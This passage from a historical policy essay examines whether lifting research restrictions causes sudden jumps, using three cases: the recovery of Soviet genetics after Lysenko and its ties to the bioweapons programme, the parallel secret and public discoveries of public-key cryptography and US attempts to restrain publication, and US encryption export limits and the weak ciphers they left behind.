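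Later assessments are less enthusiastic than Parisi's. Konashev (2020), in *Soviet genetics and the communist party*, dates the restoration of genetics to the late 1960s and calls the resurgence "not as successful as geneticists would have liked". The worst gap was in molecular biology, the study of how molecules such as DNA carry and use genetic information. By 1965, foreign scientists had published the structure of DNA and worked out much of the genetic code. But according to Zilinskas, most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s still did not understand molecular biology, let alone how to apply genetic engineering.

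Nobody seems to have measured the recovery directly by counting Soviet genetics papers, or citations to them, for each year from the 1930s to the 1980s. Historians of the episode rely instead on institutions and testimony. The existing citation data start late and cover whole branches of science. Garfield (1990), in *The Russians Are Coming!*, analysed Soviet papers from 1973 to 1988 and found that physics dominated, with chemistry and the life sciences second. This is consistent with a lasting weakness in genetics, but it cannot show how far or when the field had recovered.

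Anyone making such a count would still have to choose a baseline. Extending the trend of the 1920s and early 1930s to 1965 would put the Soviet Union near the front of world genetics. A trend that started with the executions in 1936 might put it far behind even without the ban. World genetics also sped up in the 1950s, so Soviet genetics could have returned to its own best rate of progress and still fallen further behind.

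The evidence suggests that Soviet genetics grew quickly after 1964 but did not fully catch up. Growth must have been fast in percentage terms because the field started from so little, and the new journal and institutes are hard to explain otherwise. But if the backlog had allowed the field to catch up fully within a few years, Soviet molecular biologists would have been competing with the leading foreign laboratories by about 1970. Instead, their own advocates were warning at that time that the gap might become unbridgeable.

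The slow recovery of Soviet genetics is only weak evidence against the overhang argument, because the restrictions ended gradually. They loosened over ten years and tightened again in places, and many of the people who had enforced them stayed in office. A pause in research also may not resemble a ban that replaced a science with a false doctrine and dismissed its teachers. The case does show that a country can have access to a large stock of published foreign results for years and still recover slowly.

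Eastern Europe might allow a better test, because communist governments there upheld Lysenko's doctrine for different lengths of time. East Germany largely ignored it. Hungary began to undo it in 1953, articles promoting it disappeared from the Polish press after 1956, and in Romania it lasted until the mid-1960s. If longer bans did more lasting damage, Romanian genetics should have recovered more slowly than Hungarian genetics. The countries differed in many other ways, but comparing them would not require guessing how Soviet genetics would have developed if left alone.

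### Why the recovery was slow

The shortage of trained people is the best-supported explanation. Someone who entered university at 18 in the autumn of 1948 was 35 in the autumn of 1965. In a normal field, people of that age run most of the experiments and are beginning to train students. In the Soviet Union, outside a few places such as Leningrad, they had learned Lysenko's biology. The older geneticists who remembered the subject had spent years in other jobs, and many were close to retirement. Parisi noticed that genetics papers were coming from many kinds of medical and agricultural stations, and even from non-scientific bodies, partly because geneticists had scattered and disguised themselves during the ban. These geneticists could restart research fairly soon, but they could not also teach a whole missing generation of students at the same time.

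Lysenko's followers also kept many of their posts. Borinskaya and colleagues report that after 1964 they still ran the agricultural academy and departments and faculties in agricultural colleges and even several universities, and went on training supporters there. Lobanov remained president of the academy until 1978. Zilinskas adds that other followers kept control of laboratories through seniority. Gordin (2018), in *Lysenko unemployed*, rejects the familiar story of Lysenko's rise and fall partly for this reason, and stresses that the institutions behind a discredited theory need dismantling as well as the theory.

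Some of the old quarrels carried over into the new institutions. In 1948 Nikolai Turbin took over the Leningrad genetics department when the university dismissed Mikhail Lobashev. Turbin later turned on Lysenko and wrote the 1952 attack in the botanical journal. In 1965 Turbin and Lobashev both sat on the board of *Genetika*, together with Rapoport. *History of Soviet Genetics*, a set of lecture notes from Memorial University in Canada, claims that Dubinin monopolised the field after Lysenko, but the notes are weak evidence for such a serious charge.

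Scientists could not openly criticize Lysenko until the mid-1980s, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, or until about 1990, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. The latter reports that Soviet publishers could not print a first-hand history of the affair by the biologist Zhores Medvedev. After an English translation came out, the authorities confined him to a psychiatric hospital, and later barred him from returning from a research visit to London. The ban on criticism protected the men who had run the purge, because nobody could argue in print that they should be removed.

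Limited contact with foreign scientists probably slowed ordinary researchers more than the leaders. The Scientist's *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?* reports that, across all fields, only 17% of about 29,300 Soviet articles in 1984 appeared in non-Soviet journals, and the share was the same in 1987. Highly cited Soviet papers fell into two groups, one that Soviet scientists cited in Soviet journals and another that foreigners cited in international ones. But news of major discoveries still reached Soviet scientists. The biochemist Aleksandr Baev recalled that a November 1969 paper in *Nature* on isolating a set of bacterial genes had caught his attention, and that he began preparing for molecular biology soon afterwards. He helped to found the 1972 laboratory for microorganisms. Baev had the information he needed soon after it was published, so ignorance of foreign work cannot explain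 why the country had no such laboratory earlier.

The evidence about equipment is indirect and consists mainly of what scientists were willing to do for better funding. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist who later defected to Britain, received an unlimited budget in 1974 to equip a laboratory and hire 400 of the best scientists, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). The stated purpose was to let Soviet basic research in microbiology compete with the West. The offer implies that ordinary laboratories could not compete, but it doesn't show whether they lacked instruments, chemicals or staff, and the ban need not have caused any of these shortages.

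Some of the lag would have existed without Lysenko. The Party controlled appointments throughout Soviet science, down to the heads of laboratories, and rewarded loyalty. Garfield found that scientists outside the Academy of Sciences drew more citations than members, which suggests that rank was a poor guide to scientific influence. Chemistry also trailed physics in his data, although it had suffered no ban as severe as the one on genetics. The bomb project had brought physics money and protected it from ideologists. Without the ban, Soviet genetics might have resembled Soviet chemistry, respectable but short of the world's best. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the ban was not the only cause of the gap between Soviet and American molecular biology in 1970.

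### Catching up with military money

By the end of the 1960s, an ambitious Soviet biologist who wanted to catch up with the West needed a well-funded patron. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist of natural compounds, found one in the armed forces. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. Zilinskas argues that Ovchinnikov feared the West was getting further ahead in biology and decided that promising weapons was the quickest way to win support.

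Part of this story is hearsay. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 on the military need for modern biotechnology, but he had never read it and knew of it from friends. Ovchinnikov supposedly complained that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. The evidence for Ovchinnikov's importance is stronger, because nearly all the former weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and the historian Milton Leitenberg named Ovchinnikov as their most influential advocate. Several thought he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the money and power that came with them.

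Two government edicts followed. The first, a top-secret edict in 1971, made biotechnology a military priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked on biological weapons. The second, in 1974, covered medicine, agriculture and industry. No published budget shows how the money was divided, so nobody can say how much of the recovery in molecular biology the weapons programme paid for. The programme certainly employed many people. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The present director of Ovchinnikov's old institute remembers that five institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part, with strong financial support.

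The weapons programme dated from 1928, before the ban on genetics, and the generals had their own reasons to expand it. They believed, or found it useful to believe, that the United States was still developing biological weapons after President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge, was also defending the programme against colleagues in the defence ministry who considered it ineffective. The ban contributed to the expansion by leaving civilian biology so far behind that its leading advocate asked the military for help.

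#### Openness

The programme put a newly freed science back under restriction. Zilinskas writes that officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, in April 1972. The treaty took effect in March 1975, and from then on the whole programme violated it. Concealment was easy because the treaty did not provide for on-site inspection, a clause that American and Soviet negotiators had removed from the British draft.

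Many of the scientists were deceived about the work. Security officers told staff at secret laboratories that the Americans were doing the same thing. According to The Guardian, Pasechnik realised what his laboratory was for only once it was running. Nearly 50 institutes and plants worked under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, and foreign governments did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Leitenberg noted in 2014 that outsiders had still not seen inside three defence ministry laboratories.

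Secrecy on this scale also limited how much the catch-up effort could help Soviet biology in general. A scientist in a weapons institute could use foreign results but couldn't freely publish new ones, train outside students or explain a failure to colleagues elsewhere. Soviet biologists outside the secret institutes may have missed chances to build on that research, as American inventors outside the war effort did, though nobody has measured the loss.

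#### Safety

Western biologists publicly paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 while they settled on safety rules. Soviet weapons laboratories were expanding in the same period without outside scrutiny, and secrecy made it harder to learn from mistakes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and for years the government blamed tainted meat. Leitenberg found that even in 1990 the Soviet stockpile consisted of organisms that had not been genetically modified. A programme with no access to molecular biology could therefore have had the same accident, so it does not show that imported genetics was dangerous to the people working with it.

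The aftermath was better than many feared. After the Soviet Union broke up, American and European money helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work. Leitenberg reports that virtually no weapons knowledge or material appears to have spread from the programme to others.

### Harm from the ban and harm after it

Some of the worst persecution of Soviet geneticists came before the ban. The executions of the 1930s and Vavilov's death were part of Stalin's terror, which also killed engineers, officers and people with no connection to science. These deaths weakened the field's later recovery, but they were not a necessary part of banning a line of research.

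The ban removed thousands of people from their posts, destroyed strains and textbooks, and kept real genetics out of most classrooms for sixteen years. It also did practical harm outside science. Hybrid maize, the subject of Keldysh's complaint, was a crop the country needed, and doctors lacked a working knowledge of heredity. All of this would have been harmful even if the field had recovered immediately.

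After 1964 the damage came from choices the government could have made differently. It could have removed Lysenko's appointees, let historians write about him, and paid for molecular biology without asking for weapons in return. Soviet molecular biology became dangerous because the people trying to speed up a slow field accepted secret military work in exchange for funding. This happened without the sudden acceleration predicted in the overhang argument.

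It is harder to say whether the ban on genetics made the weapons programme larger. Zilinskas blames Lysenko's influence for the poor results of Soviet military microbiology in the 1960s, so for a time the ban held the weapons scientists back too. Without it, Soviet biologists would have had better laboratories by 1970 and depended less on military support, but the military would also have had better biologists to recruit. A flourishing field could still serve the military, as Soviet physics had when it produced the atomic bomb.

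## Public-key cryptography, discovered in secret and again in public

British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until December 1997. American academics independently found the same methods in 1976 and 1977, and US officials then tried to restrain what these academics and others published. The case therefore offers two releases to examine, one in the late 1970s, when the attempt to restrain academic work largely failed, and one in 1997, when the British disclosed what they had known.

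### How strangers can agree on a secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance. An army had to produce huge numbers of keys, deliver them safely and guard them. Public-key cryptography removes most of this work. In one form, each person publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a matching private key that decrypts those messages. In another form, called key exchange, two people send each other numbers in the open and both compute the same secret number, which an eavesdropper cannot work out.

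Here is a small key exchange. Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17.

1. Alice secretly picks 6. She calculates 3⁶ = 729, divides by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15.
2. Bob secretly picks 7. He calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, divides by 17 and sends Alice the remainder, 11.
3. Alice raises Bob's 11 to the power 6 and divides by 17. The remainder is 8.
4. Bob raises Alice's 15 to the power 7 and divides by 17. The remainder is also 8.

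Both have found the remainder of 3 raised to the power 6 × 7, so they always agree and can use the 8 as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11. To get the 8, she needs to know which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15. With numbers this small she can try every possibility in a minute, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no published method would let an ordinary computer finish in a reasonable time.

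RSA, the best-known public-key method, relies on multiplication instead. The recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. The owner of a private key can also use it to add a digital signature to a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key to confirm who sent the message.

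### The discovery at GCHQ

James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In his 1987 account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone in the 1960s, himself included, thought secure communication without a shared secret was impossible. He changed his mind after finding a 1944 Bell Telephone report that described a way to protect phone calls. The listener would add noise to the line while the other person spoke, then subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the callers needed no shared key because the listener took part in the encryption.

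Ellis asked himself in bed one night whether ordinary written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that they could. He wrote it up in January 1970. The proof used three imaginary look-up tables, none of them secret. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient looks up that entry and the random number in the third table, which gives the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody else can work backwards to the message. However, no one could build tables that big.

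Finding a practical method took almost four years. Ellis considered his number theory weak and left the problem to colleagues. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks proposed a method based on multiplying two primes, which was essentially RSA. Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed one based on raising numbers to secret powers. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson (1974) noted that his method had to transmit three bits for every bit of the message, and that its security depended on nobody finding a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem. He later devised the simpler exchange that Alice and Bob used above, and wrote it up in August 1976.

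GCHQ put none of this into wide use. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never understood what they had, because soldiers work in a hierarchy and rarely need to communicate securely with strangers. This is slightly overstated, since Ellis started from the armed forces' trouble with keys. But Schneier is probably right that people trying to secure business and private messages saw uses that a military agency did not, including digital signatures.

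The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, also knew of the British work and still had doubts about public-key cryptography (PKC) in 1981. In lectures for its staff that year, the agency said that the keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long, the arithmetic was complicated, and an impostor could supply a false public key. The lecturer was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future", though he thought it might help to deliver ordinary keys to small groups. That later became one of its main uses, on a far larger scale.

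### The same discovery in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, but had no practical method. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a short history from NSA's history centre, reports that Ellis wrote a classified paper about their work in July, in which he judged that they had little idea how to make it work. A month later Diffie and Hellman had the key exchange, which they published in November in "New Directions in Cryptography", together with the idea of digital signatures. An NSA official had already concluded in an October memo that non-secret encryption, as GCHQ called it, was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

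Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA in an internal report in April 1977 and in a journal in February 1978. After *Scientific American* wrote about the method in August 1977, the three men received 7,000 requests for the report, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

| Idea | Written up in secret at GCHQ | Made public by academics | Secret lead |
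|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | about 6½ years |
| Encryption with a product of two primes (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Key exchange | August 1976 (devised earlier) | November 1976 | at least 3 months |
| Digital signatures | Not before the academics | November 1976 | none |
| Encryption based on the knapsack problem | Not before the academics | October 1977 | none |

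Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle built a public-key method on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis admitted that GCHQ had not anticipated this method.

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. Academics took ten months to get from the general idea to RSA, while GCHQ had taken almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. With so few discoveries to compare, luck could explain the difference, but it may also have helped that the academics could discuss the problem openly and invite anyone to try it.

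### Attempts to restrain the academics

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on information theory. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking arms export law by publishing on cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

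Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publishing was legal, but said the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court disagreed. The lawyer also advised against letting graduate students present their papers. At the symposium in October, Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, stood silently on stage while Hellman presented for them. The government took no action.

Secrecy orders had more legal force. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the patent office put the device under a secrecy order, backed by the threat of a fine and prison. Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled voice calls. After protests and press coverage, the office withdrew the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and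 the order on Nicolai's device in October.

NSA also tried to influence the work through research grants. Under a 1977 arrangement, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, let NSA review cryptography proposals but kept the final decision. NSA had seen an earlier proposal from Rivest, who used the resulting grant to help develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". In 1980 Inman wrote to NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and NSA suggested that the two researchers discuss funding with it instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. NSF approved his grant in December 1980. MIT objected to a grant clause on reporting sensitive results and negotiated new wording before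 NSF funded Rivest in September 1981.

Meanwhile, an NSA panel had given Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. Inman first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts private nuclear research, but found no political support. He then appealed publicly to academics, arguing that unrestrained publication could damage national security. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and recommended a voluntary trial, which began in 1981. Authors could send NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would suggest changes, deletions or delays. Authors could appeal to a five-member committee and ignore the result.

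By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein gives no later total and does not say what changed in the two papers. The system lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) credits these talks with a consensus that some security review was legitimate, but the consensus was limited. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent opposing any restraint, partly because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. NSA was also unhappy, because journals were considering manuscripts at the same time as its reviewers and it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

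### The case for restraint and the case for publishing

Wallerstein lists three government fears about open publication. Foreign governments might adopt codes that NSA could not break, learn that their existing codes were weak, or find ways to attack American ones. The last fear was more serious because encryption equipment stays in use for decades, so one published discovery could shorten the life of many machines at once. Some American machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

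In the 1981 NSA lectures, the lecturer worried more about educating foreign governments than about endangering American codes. The Soviet Union already had sophisticated cryptography, but other countries might learn a great deal from American mathematicians. The lecturer also complained that NSA spent tens of millions of dollars trying to learn about Soviet codes, while the Soviet Union published nothing about them. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, had written in 1979 that growing public knowledge would certainly erode the agency's technical lead.

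Hellman accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the Second World War. In a memo to Stanford's lawyer, he argued that circumstances had changed, because businesses now kept and sent valuable information by computer. Weak commercial encryption, he argued, therefore threatened both privacy and national security. He also said he had tried to avoid sensitive topics, but NSA staff would not tell him what they were. Other academics pointed out that nobody could cleanly separate cryptography from ordinary mathematics, such as the study of which problems are hard for computers. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review found that "security through secrecy" would discourage science and eventually weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

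The worst government fears do not seem to have come true. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so NSA lost less intelligence than it had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Bomgardner also says that NSA continued its mission successfully. But both come from the intelligence world, and the records that could confirm their judgement are secret. Inman added that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect company and government information. Hellman came to regret listening to his ego during the dispute instead of trying to understand both sides.

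### What grew after restraint failed

Open research grew quickly from a tiny base. NSA's lecturer recalled that little had appeared in print on cryptography before about 1970. In August 1981 researchers held a conference on the subject, CRYPTO 81, in Santa Barbara, California. The papers RankDBLP lists for it covered public-key methods, passwords, market trends and a way to flip a coin fairly by telephone. But Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers in 1982, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year.

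This growth could not have come from a released knowledge backlog, because GCHQ and NSA kept their results secret throughout. It came from new ideas, and from computer networks that gave people a reason to want encryption. Better computers may have acted as an input backlog, since they made calculations with very large numbers practical. But no law had kept academics from using them for cryptography before 1976, and later attempts to restrain the work hardly interrupted it. Public research never stopped for long enough to test whether growth would jump when a halt ended.

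Commercial products spread much more slowly than papers. The US government published a standard cipher for commercial use, the Data Encryption Standard, in January 1977, but four years later NSA's lecturer saw "no rush to acquire equipments in quantity". He suggested that customers felt less threatened than experts had expected, and that the supporting government standards were slow to appear. A 1981 report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, predicted that the hardware cost of strong encryption would become negligible within five to ten years.

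Besides cost, public-key products faced government restrictions and a patent. In 1982 the government's standards bureau asked for proposals for a public-key standard, but shelved the plan at NSA's request. Export limits restricted what American firms could sell abroad. RSA was under a US patent until September 2000, when, according to Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC)*, software developers everywhere could first include it freely. The restrictions on products continued after those on papers had failed, so the slow growth in products is weak evidence against the overhang argument.

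Open research also improved safety practice, which in cryptography includes finding weak methods before people depend on them. One paper at CRYPTO 81 gave a fast solution to a version of the knapsack problem, and by 1987 Ellis was describing encryption based on that problem as weak. Academics could test each other's methods this way only because they published them. NSA also began helping with civilian security. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes the agency's protective branch quietly working to secure American communications, starting some time before the late 1990s.

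### What changed when GCHQ disclosed its work

Very little changed when GCHQ put Ellis's account online in December 1997. Ellis had died on 25 November, and Cocks described the work in a public lecture a few weeks later. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that the account was the first of six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the British claim to a parallel discovery. In *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (1997) told a mailing list that it was the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. Schneier called the news "an interesting footnote" to the field's history.

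The disclosure changed who got credit for the discoveries, but gave engineers nothing new to build. Encryption spread rapidly in the following years as people began to shop and bank online, but it used methods that had been public for two decades. By then academics had also gone well beyond what GCHQ disclosed. According to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019), Ellis once told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did".

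GCHQ's choice of what to release also helps explain why there was no jump. Ellis wrote that agencies normally reveal such secrets only once further secrecy can bring no benefit, and that he would mention only techniques that were already public. Like the American officials who lifted wartime secrecy orders in 1945, GCHQ released what it considered safe. We therefore cannot tell from its disclosure what would have happened if the agency had published an important discovery that outsiders had not yet made.

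### How rediscovery drains a backlog

A knowledge backlog can cause a jump only if it contains something outsiders do not know. Each time they rediscover a secret result, the backlog shrinks, even if the result stays classified. GCHQ kept its version of RSA secret for 24 years, but outsiders rediscovered it after about three and a half.

Suppose an agency makes two discoveries a year and outsiders rediscover each one three and a half years later. After the first few years, the backlog stays at seven discoveries (2 × 3½), whether secrecy lasts ten years or fifty, because outsiders rediscover old ones as fast as the agency makes new ones. If outsiders never rediscovered anything, the backlog would reach 20 discoveries after ten years and 100 after fifty.

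Outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography quickly because the work required mathematics and modest computing rather than rare materials, computer networks had given civilians their own reason to do it, and they were free to try. If a law like the Atomic Energy Act had covered cryptography in the mid-1970s and survived in court, Diffie and Hellman might have had to stop, and GCHQ's results could have remained unknown for much longer. Wartime secrecy orders also left outsiders free to invent, yet Gross found fewer follow-on inventions while the orders lasted, so freedom to work on a problem doesn't guarantee that someone will solve it promptly.

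Rediscovery spreads the release over time, but it also means the agency no longer controls the timing. Insiders may not expect a rediscovery, as Ellis did not in July 1976, when Diffie and Hellman were about a month from a working method.

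## Export limits on encryption and the weak ciphers that outlived them

By the early 1980s American academics were largely free to publish on cryptography, but American companies could not freely sell strong encryption abroad until 2000. Because the methods were already public, ending the export limits let companies sell more products abroad but did not release new knowledge. The case is a test of how quickly a known technology spreads once its makers can sell it. The weak ciphers that outlived the limits also show how a restriction can reduce safety long after it ends.

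### Why exported software had short keys

Until late 1996, encryption products were on the US Munitions List. The State Department regulated them under the Arms Export Control Act, according to a White House executive order (1996). Vermeer writes that products above a certain strength failed the national security review unless they had an exemption for key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare decryption key for authorised requests. The limits applied to exports, not to domestic use.

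The strength of a cipher depends largely on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard, has 65,536 times as many. Web software for export typically used 40-bit cipher keys and public keys of no more than 512 bits. (Public keys have to be longer because attackers have much faster methods than trying every possibility.)

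*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes how some of this software shortened its keys in SSL 2.0, an early system for encrypting web traffic. The browser created a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40.

The government wanted keys that would stop ordinary criminals but not its own intelligence agencies. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that the government considered 512-bit RSA keys strong enough for everyday use, yet could break them when it needed to.

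### The arguments over the limits

In a November memorandum, the White House (1996) argued that encryption in the hands of international criminal organisations could threaten the safety of Americans at home and abroad, but acknowledged that people increasingly used encryption for legitimate privacy and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy. Officials thought the limits could work because there were few major suppliers. In 2001, the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that a core group of companies provided much of the world's cryptography, and that the countries learning to make it mostly shared American security concerns.

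Software companies replied that the limits covered fairly weak encryption that foreigners could easily buy elsewhere, so they mainly took business away from American firms. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) summarised this complaint when the rules changed. A government advisory committee had largely agreed in 1998, finding that many business customers treated encryption as an item on a checklist and would not buy software without it.

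The committee's best example was Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. German banks could not get strong encryption in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft, so Brokat sold it to them. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The export limits had given it a way into a much larger business. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) quote this account in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* and also found foreign firms advertising that American products meant red tape and possibly weak encryption.

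According to the same committee, foreign governments and security companies often told customers that every American product had a back door for US officials. The claim was false, but the government's push for spare keys made it easy to believe.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and NSA was less alarming. It found that American companies still dominated the world software market and that some foreign products were less secure than advertised. But customers had no way to check, so they sometimes chose the foreign product. It also reported that export limits might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. If so, the limits also weakened products sold in the United States, where no law required short keys.

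### How the limits ended

The 1996 order moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. This changed who was in charge more than it changed what companies could sell. The rule that carried out the transfer, published in the Federal Register (1996), linked the transfer to a plan for managing encryption keys worldwide.

In December 1998 the United States and other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to lift controls on the weakest encryption products, including 56-bit encryption, 64-bit mass-market products and 512-bit key management. The United States changed its own rules to match in January 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). By then the 512-bit limit had lost much of its value, because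 researchers had factored an RSA key of that length in 1999.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) made a more important change in January 2000 by letting companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users, and sell retail products to governments. In October the bureau dropped a 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. In 2007 most products still needed a one-time technical review, and a few, such as high-end network equipment, needed a licence for sale to certain governments.

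The main release was therefore quite sudden, but strong encryption had been getting past the limits for years. Vermeer judges that the limits probably slowed its spread worldwide, though determined users could still get it. Those users were probably the ones the security agencies worried about most.

### Foreign products before and after 2000

The number of foreign encryption products grew while the limits were in force. A survey that began in 1993 had found 656 foreign products and 963 American ones by December 1997. Hoffman and colleagues updated the foreign count in 1999 and found 805 products from 35 countries, an increase of more than a fifth in about a year and a half. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than the Data Encryption Standard. The new producers included companies in Estonia, South Korea and Turkey, and the number of Japanese products rose from 6 to 18.

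These figures show that foreigners could make and buy strong encryption, but not how many people used it, because each product counted once regardless of how many customers it had. Some of the increase may also have come from a longer search, since the researchers concentrated on finding products that were new since the last survey or that they had missed earlier. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the limits, paid for part of the work. The count also can't show that the limits caused the growth, because the internet was expanding rapidly and Hoffman and colleagues expected that the number of American products had risen too.

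A later survey gives no sign of a burst after the limits ended. Schneier (2016), in *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, found at least 865 products worldwide, including more than 560 from outside the United States. That is fewer foreign products than in 1999, though differences in method could explain the drop. American companies made up half of the companies in the 1997 survey but a third of the sellers in 2016. If the limits had held back many American firms, one might expect their share to have risen after 2000. But these shares are based on the number of companies, so a few American firms could still have gained most of the users.

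### Slow uptake on the web

The best available measure of use is the share of websites that offered HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 539,000 of the million most popular domains offered it in March 2015, fifteen years after the main release from export limits. In early 2016, Aviram and colleagues counted 611,000 of the top million, of which 456,000 had a certificate that browsers trusted as proof of the site's identity. Both scans counted sites that offered encryption, whether or not visitors normally used it.

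These scans came too late to show whether uptake jumped in 2000 or 2001. The web as a whole did not move quickly to encryption, since nearly half of the most popular sites still lacked it in 2015. A jump in 2000 would also be hard to attribute to the change in export limits, because the American patent on RSA ended that September, eight months after the limits changed. Online shopping and banking were also growing, which gave companies a new reason to encrypt.

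The limits probably slowed the adoption of encryption before 2000. Vermeer concludes that they held it back even inside the United States, which fits the 1996 finding about general-purpose software. But they can't easily explain why so many sites went without encryption for another fifteen years after companies became free to sell strong products almost anywhere.

Cost and weak demand are more likely reasons. The NSA lecturer had already noticed in 1981 that few customers were in a hurry to buy encryption equipment. A website owner in the 2000s had to obtain a certificate and maintain the software, and a site that only published news or recipes had little obvious reason to bother. In conference slides, Aviram (2016) mentions the price of certificates as one reason organisations used the same key on several servers. This is evidence that price affected security decisions, though it doesn't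 show how many sites went without encryption because of it.

### How a tolerable key became a weak one

Every time computers double in speed, a key effectively loses one bit of protection. Aviram and colleagues tested 515 million keys a second on a graphics card that cost about $400. The table shows how long one such card would need to try every key of a given length at that speed. Speeds vary between ciphers, and on average an attacker finds the key halfway through.

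| Key length | Possible keys | Time for one card |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 36 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 4.4 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 1,100 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²² years |

If the computing power available for $400 doubled every eighteen months between 1995 and 2015, it grew about 10,000-fold, and the 36-minute search would have taken roughly eight months in 1995. A government with thousands of machines could have finished the search in hours, but a thief with one computer would usually have looked for an easier target.

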